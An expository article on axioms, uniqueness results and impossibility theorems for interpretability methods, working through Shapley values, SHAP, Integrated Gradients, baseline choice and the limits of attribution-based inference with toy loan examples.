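# Axioms and impossibility theorems for evaluating interpretability methods

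## What is an axiom for explanations, and what does an impossibility theorem show?

Interpretability methods explain what a machine-learning model does. Some give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Others produce a rule that reproduces the model's decision, describe a change to the input that would have changed that decision, or pick out parts inside the model. People who rely on these explanations usually want them to match the model, be short, and not change without reason. In this field, an axiom is such a requirement written as a formal property that a method either has or lacks. An impossibility theorem shows that no method has all the properties on some list, at least for a given class of models. Arrow's theorem about voting rules is the best-known result of this form.

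Axioms for explanations are requirements that somebody proposes and others may reject, not self-evident truths. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe them as "formal properties of explainers". Not everyone in the field writes them down. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers simply asserted interpretability, which had no formal technical meaning. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers introduced a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The model agreed with the researchers' own reading on 88% of a small sample, so these figures are rough, but the gap between them is wide.

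### A small loan model

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the model

f(x) = x₁ + x₂

where x₁ is yearly income and x₂ is savings, both in units of $10,000. The lender approves anyone who scores 5.5 or more. Alice earns $20,000 and has $20,000 saved, so her input is x = (2, 2), her score is 4, and the lender refuses her. No real lender would use anything so crude, but most of the conflicts between axioms already show up in models of about this size.

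An explanation method is a function Φ that takes the model f, usually an input x, and often a baseline b, and returns an explanation. The baseline is the reference point against which Alice's score counts as low. It can be one input or a distribution of inputs. SHAP, a popular method built on Shapley values, typically uses the training data, while Integrated Gradients typically uses a single example. Alice's baseline will be a typical approved applicant, b = (3, 3), who scores 6.

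The simplest explanation of Alice's score is a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers φ = (φ₁, φ₂), one per feature. For this model the natural choice is φⱼ = xⱼ − bⱼ, which gives −1 for income and −1 for savings. Each feature lowers her score by one point relative to the typical approved applicant's.

### Five requirements

**Additive completeness** requires the attributions to account for the whole gap between the output and the baseline output:

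φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(b)

where d is the number of features. If the baseline is a distribution, the average output over that distribution replaces f(b). Alice's attributions pass, since −1 − 1 = 4 − 6. They also depend heavily on the baseline. Against an applicant with nothing, b = (0, 0), the same formula gives +2 and +2, and both features now count in her favour.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, warn that requiring the attributions to sum to f(x) itself, without subtracting a baseline, leads to a contradiction. For example, if a constant model gives everyone a score of 5, no feature affects the output, so another common axiom, which they call sensitivity, requires every feature to get zero. The attributions then sum to 0, although they were required to sum to 5.

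**Fidelity**, or faithfulness, requires the explanation to agree with what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation; an explanation can easily have one without the other. Fidelity has many formulas. One of the best known, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare with several rivals, is infidelity. It perturbs the input by a random amount I and compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that occurs:

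infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

where φ·I means φ₁I₁ + … + φ_dI_d. Lower is better. For the loan model the attribution (1, 1) has infidelity zero, because an extra $10,000 of either kind always adds one point. But Alice's attribution was (−1, −1), which does badly on this score, and (1, 1) sums to 2 where additive completeness demands −2. The two formulas expect different kinds of number. Infidelity wants slopes, meaning points per $10,000, and additive completeness wants contributions, meaning points gained or lost against the baseline. Here one can convert between them by dividing each contribution by the distance from the baseline. Still, somebody who said only that attributions should be "complete and faithful" would have asked for two things that no single pair of numbers can satisfy for Alice.

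**Sparsity** requires the explanation to use few features, rules or parts. For an attribution it is a limit k on the number of non-zero entries:

number of features j with φⱼ ≠ 0 ≤ k

**Input stability** requires a small change of the input to change the explanation only a little. Holding the model fixed, and writing z for any input within distance r of x,

‖Φ(f, z) − Φ(f, x)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − x‖

for some constant L. A weaker version only caps the size of the change, whatever the distance. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out that the weaker version lets the explanation jump abruptly inside the region, while the stronger one also limits change where the model's own prediction shifts sharply, which is exactly where a user might want the explanation to move. Alice's attributions are stable in the strong sense with L = 1. Now suppose the method instead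 names the one feature that is furthest below the baseline. If Alice earns a dollar less than she has saved, it names income. If she earns a dollar more, it names savings, and no constant L covers a jump of that kind.

**Retraining stability** concerns a change of model. Training usually involves random choices, which a number called the seed controls, so the same data and the same procedure can yield different models. The requirement is that

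Φ(f_s, x) = Φ(f_t, x)

for any two seeds s and t. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together among the lender's customers. One seed might then give 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂. Alice scores 4 under both and the typical approved applicant scores 6 under both. The attributions, however, are (−1.2, −0.8) from one and (−0.8, −1.2) from the other, so the main reason for her refusal depends on the seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe the same trouble in a credit model with income and debt-to-income ratio.

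### Several meanings of "completeness"

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also uses "complete" in the sense above, for an attribution that sums to the right total. Caraker and colleagues call a ranking of features complete when it decides every pair, and they clarify in a footnote that they do not mean the summing property. To keep the two apart, we call the summing property additive completeness and a ranking that decides every pair, with no ties, a total ranking. Alice's attributions (−1, −1) are additively complete, and for that reason they tie the two features and give no total ranking.

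Work on rules defines completeness differently again. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) studies methods that list the reasons for a whole class of decisions. It calls a method complete if every "core" feature value, meaning one that all members of the class share, appears somewhere in the explanation. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024), a complete method leaves out no valid explanation. *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* (Potyka, Yin and Toni) requires that whenever X affects Y, the explanation includes that fact. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) treats completeness as one half of fidelity, and Shanklin and colleagues note that some papers use it as a synonym for faithfulness. A theorem showing that completeness conflicts with another property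 is therefore hard to interpret without the paper's definition.

### Impossibility, characterisation and counterexample

Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove all three of the main kinds of result in one paper, using college admissions as the running example. Their college denies everyone who fails the entrance exam. Among those who pass, it admits anyone who has applied before, has work experience, or has good grades. Passing the exam is therefore core to "admit". Nothing is core to "deny", because applicants can be denied either for failing the exam or for meeting none of the other three conditions.

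The impossibility theorem shows that no method can always satisfy three axioms together: every class gets at least one reason, no reason is empty, and reasons contain only core values. The class "deny" has no core values, so a method that uses only core values must return either no reason or an empty one, and both break an axiom. The argument doesn't depend on how the method works, so it also applies to methods nobody has invented yet.

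A characterisation theorem proves that exactly one method, or one family of methods, has a given list of properties. Amgoud and Ben-Naim use four other axioms: reasons contain nothing superfluous; each reason fits at least one member of its class; every member of the class has some reason that fits it; and reasons for different classes never fit the same case. The only method that satisfies all four lists every minimal set of values sufficient for the class. Results of this kind have done a lot to promote Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, because a user who accepts the axioms is left with only one method.

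The remaining kind is a proof that one named method lacks a property, which takes only a single counterexample. The method just described gives "passed the exam and has applied before" as a reason for admission. Having applied before is not core, because first-time applicants with work experience also get in, so the method breaks the axiom that allows only core values. This result is weak on its own, since another method might satisfy the axiom. Combined with the characterisation, it gives an impossibility theorem. Only one method satisfies the four axioms, and that method breaks this fifth one, so no method satisfies all five.

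Jacovi and Goldberg complain that the field has produced too many isolated counterexamples to the faithfulness of individual methods. They argue that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information, which means somebody will always find an input on which it goes wrong. This complaint is fair for refutations of single methods, but it applies less to impossibility theorems, which at least identify the requirements that conflict.

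### An impossibility proof in three lines

Alice's lender might want a method with two properties. First, the explanation must name exactly one feature, which is an extreme form of sparsity. Second, it must treat interchangeable features alike, so if swapping two features leaves the model, the input and the baseline unchanged, the explanation must name both or neither.

1. Swapping income and savings leaves f(x) = x₁ + x₂, Alice's input (2, 2) and the baseline (3, 3) unchanged, so the two features are interchangeable.
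2. The explanation must therefore name both features or neither.
3. But it must name exactly one, which is a contradiction.

No method satisfies both axioms on any class of models that includes this one. The proof shows that every method violates at least one of them in some case, but not how often this happens. For an applicant with $20,000 of income and $10,000 saved, a method that names the larger shortfall satisfies both axioms, and exact ties like Alice's may be rare among real applicants. How much such a theorem matters in practice is therefore a separate question, and usually an empirical one.

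### Ways out

An impossibility theorem covers a specific set of axioms, class of models and form of answer. If any of these changes, the proof may no longer hold.

The lender could drop the rule about interchangeable features and always name income. That is consistent but arbitrary, and Alice would wrongly infer that her savings mattered less. Or the lender could weaken "exactly one" to "at most one", but then a blank notice would satisfy both axioms, which is presumably why lists of axioms often include one that forbids empty explanations. Fidelity can be relaxed without being dropped, because it comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. Taimeskhanov and Garreau are more radical. They think the usual axioms for attributions are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity, which requires the attributions for a sum of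 two models to equal the sum of the two models' attributions. Giving up any one axiom is sure to remove the conflict only if the incompatible set is minimal, meaning that whichever axiom is dropped, the rest can all hold together. Amgoud and colleagues therefore identify the minimal incompatible sets among their axioms, along with the maximal compatible ones.

Restricting the models also avoids the impossibility. If savings had a weight of 1.1 and income a weight of 1, the features would no longer be interchangeable and the method could name savings. Bilodeau and colleagues say that fully general impossibility results are "unobtainable" for attributions, because most methods describe linear models correctly. Their own theorems need a class of models rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do. Some theorems also include conditions on the model's circumstances.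 *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) shows that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. A simple enough environment would avoid this impossibility, but the designer of an explanation method cannot make the environment simpler.

The most sensible course for Alice is to allow a different kind of answer, one that names both features. American law also favours this. A US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules for credit scoring, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. Caraker and colleagues likewise accept ties between features when retraining would reverse their order. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail on some very simple functions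 with correlated features, where attributions to groups of features succeed. Another option is to toss a coin between income and savings, which treats the two alike on average but can give different reasons to two applicants with identical finances.

### Properties of methods and properties of scores

All the axioms so far constrain a method, which is a function that returns explanations. Researchers also use scores, such as infidelity, which take an explanation and the model and return a grade. One can check additive completeness by addition, without a score. But the claim that a method is faithful is incomplete unless one specifies the score, because scores can disagree.

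Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity and two other scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the features named in the explanation are kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are deleted, so a large fall is good. A second lender shows how these two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. It approves anyone who has a high income and a permanent job, and anyone who has large savings and a guarantor. Bob has all four. One explanation of his approval names his income and job, and another names his income and savings. The first ranks higher on sufficiency, because the lender would still approve Bob with only his income and job, but not with only his income and savings. The second ranks higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting his income and savings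 leaves him unable to qualify either way, whereas deleting his income and job still lets him qualify through his savings and guarantor.

Scores can have their own axioms, which would make no sense for a method. For instance, Shanklin and colleagues require that when a score combines many comparisons into one number, a better result on any one comparison never lowers that number. A score can meet this condition and still measure the wrong thing, and a method can score well without having any of the five properties defined above.

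## Which axioms lead to Shapley values and Integrated Gradients?

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group might divide what they earn together. A game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives the earnings v(S) of every coalition S, meaning every subset of the players. The empty coalition earns nothing. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed four axioms for the players' shares φ₁(v), …, φₙ(v):

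1. Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the earnings of the whole group.
2. Symmetry: two players get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
3. Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
4. Additivity: for two games v and w with the same players, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

If the players are features and the earnings are the model's output minus its baseline output, efficiency is the same thing as additive completeness. Exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. It gives player i the share

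φᵢ(v) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. If the players join in a random order, the fraction with the factorials is the probability that the members of S, and nobody else, have joined before i. The share is therefore the average amount that i adds on joining, over all n! orders.

### The uniqueness proof

The proof starts with scaled unanimity games. In the scaled unanimity game for a coalition T, a coalition earns a fixed number c if it includes every member of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never add anything, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which sum to c by efficiency. Each member therefore gets c/|T|, and this step doesn't use additivity.

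Every other game is a sum of games like these. With two players,

v = v({1})·u₁ + v({2})·u₂ + c·u₁₂, where c = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2})

and u₁, u₂ and u₁₂ are the unanimity games for {1}, {2} and {1,2}. Larger games break up in the same way, with one term per coalition. By additivity, a player's share in v is the sum of that player's shares in the pieces, so player 1 gets v({1}) + c/2. The term c is what the two earn only by working together, and Shapley's rule splits it evenly, whereas interaction indices report it as a separate number. Since the formula above satisfies all four axioms, it must be the rule that the proof arrives at.

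Additivity is the least obvious of the four axioms. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) object that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, and cite a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein as calling the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, the other three axioms also allow a rule that gives null players nothing and splits the total equally among everyone else. Kumar and colleagues concede that this rule would be useless for a linear model, because every feature with any effect would get the same credit.

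In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) defend linearity, which extends additivity to weighted sums. They argue that an attribution forces the model into the form of a sum, so it should at least preserve the sums the model already contains. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so linearity makes its attributions the average of the trees' attributions.

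Kumar and colleagues are more worried about models that multiply their features. If the features are independent and average zero, the Shapley values of f(x) = x₁·x₂·…·x_d all equal f(x)/d, even when one feature has an extreme value and the rest do not. The other three axioms force these equal shares even without additivity, because the expected product is zero whenever any feature is unknown, which makes the game a multiple of the unanimity game for all d features.

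### How SHAP turns a model into a game

A coalition of features has no obvious earnings, because most models cannot run on half an input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, filled the gap with an average. Their method, SHAP, uses the game

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] − E[ f(X) ]

where X is a random input from the data and x_S is the part of the explained input that belongs to the features in S. In the loan model, the coalition {income} earns the average score of people who also make $20,000 a year, minus the average score of everybody. Income and savings together earn Alice's own score minus that average, so her SHAP values sum to f(x) − E[f(X)].

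Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem replaces additivity with consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. They also argued that symmetry was redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi show with a counterexample that the theorem needs it. Their counterexample is a method that puts the features in a fixed order and credits each with what it adds to those before it. Suppose f = x₁·x₂·x₃, every feature of the explained input equals 1, and in the data the features are independent and nearly always 0. The last feature in the order then gets almost all the credit, even though the method satisfies every axiom that Lundberg and Lee kept.

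The averages are hard to compute because d features form 2^d coalitions, and each needs its own conditional distribution. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggested drawing the missing features from the data as if they were independent of the known ones. They meant this as an approximation, but it defines a different game.

A simpler game uses a single baseline b. The value of a coalition S is the model's output on an input that takes the features in S from x and the others from b, minus f(b). Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley. For Alice, the value is −1 for income alone, −1 for savings alone and −2 for both, so Baseline Shapley attributes −1 to each feature, as before.

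### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used axioms to design an attribution method for neural networks because they found experiments hard to interpret. When a method did badly in a test, they could not tell whether the method, the model, or the unnatural inputs created by the test were at fault. They began with two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

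The plain gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each feature at the input, fails sensitivity. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but it is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this failure by comparing the input with a baseline, but they can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function.

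Integrated Gradients collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ( b + t(x − b) ) dt

Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope with respect to feature j along the line, then multiplies by the change in feature j from baseline to input. It is linear, and it satisfies the dummy axiom, under which a feature that never affects the model's output gets zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call this axiom "sensitivity". Integrated Gradients also gives two features equal attributions if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

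Additive completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(t) = f(b + t(x − b)) be the output a fraction t of the way along the line. Then

g′(t) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∂f/∂xⱼ( b + t(x − b) )

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(b). Integrating the right side gives IG₁ + … + IG_d. The attributions from any other path between b and x have the same sum, provided the gradient exists almost everywhere along the path. This condition fails for f = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because f is not differentiable anywhere on the straight line between them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that Integrated Gradients is undefined in this case.

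### One model, two answers

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂² with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), so that there is one point of output to share.

Since f(1, 0) = 0 and f(0, 1) = 0, neither feature changes the output alone. Together they raise it by 1, so Baseline Shapley attributes 1/2 to each.

For Integrated Gradients, the line consists of the points (t, t). The gradient is x₂² = t² for x₁ and 2x₁x₂ = 2t² for x₂, which gives

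IG₁ = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 and IG₂ = ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

Both methods are additively complete and linear, and satisfy the dummy axiom. Symmetry does not distinguish them, because x₁ and x₂ play different roles in the model. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, but Baseline Shapley does not. This axiom requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi use (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) as an example. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

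Proportionality also settles x₁·x₂², which is not a function of the sum, if one adds affine scale invariance. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Consider the model (p·x₁ + q·x₂)³ at (1, 1), for any positive p and q. A change of units turns it into (x₁ + x₂)³ at (p, q), so x₁ must get the fraction p/(p + q) of the total (p + q)³, which is

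p(p + q)² = p³ + 2p²q + pq²

Multiplying out the model itself gives

p³·x₁³ + 3p²q·x₁²x₂ + 3pq²·x₁x₂² + q³·x₂³

By linearity, the attribution to x₁ is the same weighted sum of its attributions in the four simpler models. The two expressions must agree for every p and q, so their coefficients of pq² must match. Three times the attribution to x₁ in the model x₁·x₂² therefore equals 1, so that attribution is 1/3.

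An advantage of Baseline Shapley is that it satisfies demand monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Integrated Gradients violates this for f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0). At the input (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller feature along the whole line from the baseline, so it receives the full attribution of 1. Raising x₁ to 4 makes x₂ the smaller feature, and the attribution to x₁ drops to 0. Under Baseline Shapley, the same change raises the attribution to x₁ from 1/2 to 3/2.

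Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer Integrated Gradients' result for products like x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, where they find an equal split naive. They also admit that proportionality, which comes from dividing a joint cost or a return on investment, at first looks less sensible for machine learning. Sundararajan and colleagues also discussed the min function, and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either method's result.

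### Corrections to the uniqueness claims

The original argument that Integrated Gradients is unique had two steps, both incorrect as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path, satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and additive completeness. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that respects symmetry.

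Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the error in the first step to a theorem about cost sharing that Friedman proved in 2004. The theorem concerns monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction, and averages over such paths. Baseline Shapley, for example, averages over the n! paths that switch one feature at a time. But Friedman assumed that greater demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and then paths that double back are also allowed. Suppose a path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then reaches the input (1, 1) through (1, 0). For f = x₁·x₂, this path gives −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. All four axioms hold, although increasing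 either feature never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

They fix this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. For smooth models, a method satisfies this axiom, additive completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom if and only if it is an average over monotone paths. Under some technical conditions, the result extends to networks with kinks.

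The second step failed because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path can satisfy the axiom by following the straight line in those cases, even if it leaves the line in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance. A change of units turns the baseline into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1, …, 1). Symmetry then requires the path to follow the diagonal, and the path stays straight when the units are changed back.

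They give four sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients:

| Methods considered | Axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Additive completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| The same, for analytic models | Additive completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
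| The same, for analytic models | Credit in proportion to the exponents in a product of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

A model is analytic if it equals a Taylor series around every point. Symmetric monotonicity compares two features, which may belong to different models. If the partial derivative of the output with respect to the first feature is at least as large as that for the second everywhere between baseline and input, then the first feature's attribution per unit of change from baseline must also be at least as large as the second's. The continuity axiom requires the attributions for a model's Taylor polynomials to approach the attributions for the model as the degree increases.

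The second row also implies an impossibility theorem. Only Integrated Gradients has those five properties, and the min example shows that it lacks demand monotonicity, so no method has all six. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn expect no single best method to emerge, because research on cost sharing had already shown that no method has every desirable property.

### Choosing the baseline

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both need a baseline, but the axioms do not specify which one to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input whose output is close to zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. With a black baseline, the factor xⱼ − bⱼ is zero for every black pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that in a photograph of a blackbird, the bird's black pixels therefore get no credit. Some researchers average the results for a black and a white baseline, and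 others average the results over many training images used as baselines. Averaging preserves additive completeness.

The baseline can also be chosen to suit the explanation's purpose. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused loan applicant may be best served by a baseline that matches the applicant on everything he or she cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and all the credit goes to features the applicant can change. The same baseline would be a bad choice for an auditor, because it would hide any effect of age.

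### Choosing the game

Shapley's theorem gives one answer for each game, but the same model can be represented by many games. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result means little until someone has chosen the game.

A model that ignores one of its two features illustrates the problem. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The model outputs 1 on this input and 0 on average, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

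| Known features | Earnings if the missing features are drawn independently | Earnings if they are conditioned on the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in the third row. In the data, x₂ determines x₁, so conditioning on x₂ is enough to predict the output. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 with independent replacement, and 1/2 each with conditioning. Both pairs satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms. The model ignores x₂ in both games, but x₂ is a null player only with independent replacement.

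Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example, with the values 0 and 1, to support independent replacement. They argue that an explanation concerns what causes the output, and that the only causes are the numbers fed into the model. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, even if the features are correlated in the outside world, so the missing features should keep their ordinary distribution. On this account, SHAP's approximation was right although its theory was wrong, and later attempts to improve SHAP by conditioning more accurately were a mistake.

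Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They want two models that behave identically on the data to get the same explanation. For example, the model g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ always agrees with f on real inputs. Conditioning gives 1/2 and 1/2 for both models. Independent replacement gives 1 and 0 for f but 0 and 1 for g.

No attribution method, whether or not it uses Shapley values, can meet both camps' requirements. The dummy axiom and additive completeness together require attributions of (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. But f and g agree on the data, so they would need the same attributions if models that agree on the data must be attributed identically.

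### The dispute over independent and conditional replacement

Frye and colleagues show why their requirement matters to an auditor. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Under independent replacement, the credit for sex dropped to zero after fine-tuning, whereas the explanations produced by conditioning were much the same for both networks.

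Frye and colleagues also object that independent replacement mixes values from different people or objects, and so runs the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. In an artificial data set with 20 features, they defined an outlier as an example whose first five features contradict the other fifteen. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give those five features the largest values. Independent replacement failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditioning made far fewer errors, but they knew the exact distribution of the data, which people working with real data do not.

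Conditioning can give badly misleading attributions on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but conditioning on the training data also gave credit to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise, all ten features got identical credit, because no two patients shared a value for any feature and so any single feature was enough to identify the patient and hence the output. Smoothing the data helps, but the attributions then depend on the amount of smoothing.

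Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditioning and independent replacement a catch-22. Conditioning is hard to estimate, and they show that it also makes the credit depend on which features are listed. Suppose f = x₁·x₂, where the features are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is (1, 1). Each feature gets 1/2. If an exact copy of x₂ is added to the list, x₁ gets 2/3, while x₂ and its copy get 1/6 each. An audit would then give x₂ less credit, even though the model's output is the same for every real input. Independent replacement avoids this problem because a copy that the model ignores gets zero. However, it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on the artificial inputs that SHAP uses. Kumar and colleagues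 conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance.

In reply, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each game suits a different purpose. They recommend independent replacement for a bank's customers. They trained a model on LendingClub loans, then set hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent replacement. This is weak evidence, because the result nearly follows from the choice of model. The model was linear in the log odds, and for such a model a feature's Shapley value under independent replacement is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average.

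Chen and colleagues recommend conditioning for scientific discovery. They used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditioning spread the credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did. However, independent replacement improved when they switched to an elastic net, which spreads the weight over correlated genes during training, so part of the problem was the choice of model.

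Their division of labour is sensible, but it does not cover every case. An auditor who suspects that a lender uses postcode as a stand-in for race cares about both the model and the data. Conditioning can reveal the stand-in, but it also gives credit to race when the model uses postcode for some other reason. Neither game establishes what a user may conclude from a large attribution. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that logically irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

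Causal knowledge can also guide the choice. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom and, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, can restrict the average to orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ causes its copy x₂, x₁ gets all the credit, even in the model that uses only x₂. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps symmetry and uses how the other features would respond if someone set the known ones by hand. For linear models with two features, the result matches independent replacement when a hidden common cause links the features, and it matches conditioning when each feature influences the other. Both approaches need causal assumptions that neither the model nor the axioms can provide.

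## What can a user infer from attributions that add up to the output?

Alice's attribution for income is −1. She might take this to mean that her income holds her score down, so that earning slightly more would raise it. For the loan model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ she would be right. But a second lender could use the model

f′(x) = h(x₁) + x₂

where h(z) = 4 − z for incomes between $15,000 and $25,000, and h(z) = 3z − 6 above that. Alice still scores 4, because h(2) = 2, and the typical approved applicant still scores 6, because h(3) = 3. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both give −1 to income and −1 to savings, exactly as before. Yet an extra $1,000 a year would now lower Alice's score to 3.9, whereas the first lender would raise it to 4.1. Somebody who sees only the attributions, even together with both scores, cannot tell which lender Alice is dealing with.

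A model with such a dip is odd, but the axioms allow it, and a large neural network can have many dips. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this ambiguity affects every additively complete and linear method.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Alice is asking about recourse, or what she could change to get a better decision. She wants to know whether a small increase in income would raise the score. A developer might instead worry about a spurious feature, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and ask whether the output responds to it at all. Both questions have a yes-or-no answer that depends only on how the model behaves near the input.

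The user answers by applying some rule to the attributions. The rule might be "a negative attribution for a feature below the baseline means yes", or something much more elaborate, and it may involve tossing a coin. In statistics such a rule is a hypothesis test, and two numbers describe how good it is:

sensitivity = the lowest probability of answering "yes", over all models for which "yes" is correct

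specificity = the lowest probability of answering "no", over all models for which "no" is correct

Here these words refer to the worst model in the class, which makes them a much stricter standard than in medicine, where they usually refer to averages over patients.

The theorem is that, for every additively complete and linear method and every rule for reading it,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

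A rule that correctly identifies at least 90% of the "yes" cases for every model is therefore guaranteed to identify no more than 10% of the "no" cases. A user who ignores the attributions and says "yes" with probability p reaches the same bound, with sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p. In the worst case, no rule for reading the attributions does better than guessing.

Alice's two lenders are enough to prove the bound for her question. Let p be the probability that her rule returns "yes" for the attributions (−1, −1). "Yes" is correct for the first lender, so the sensitivity is at most p. "No" is correct for the second lender, and the rule returns it with probability 1 − p, so the specificity is at most 1 − p and the sum of the two is at most 1.

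### Changing the model far from the input

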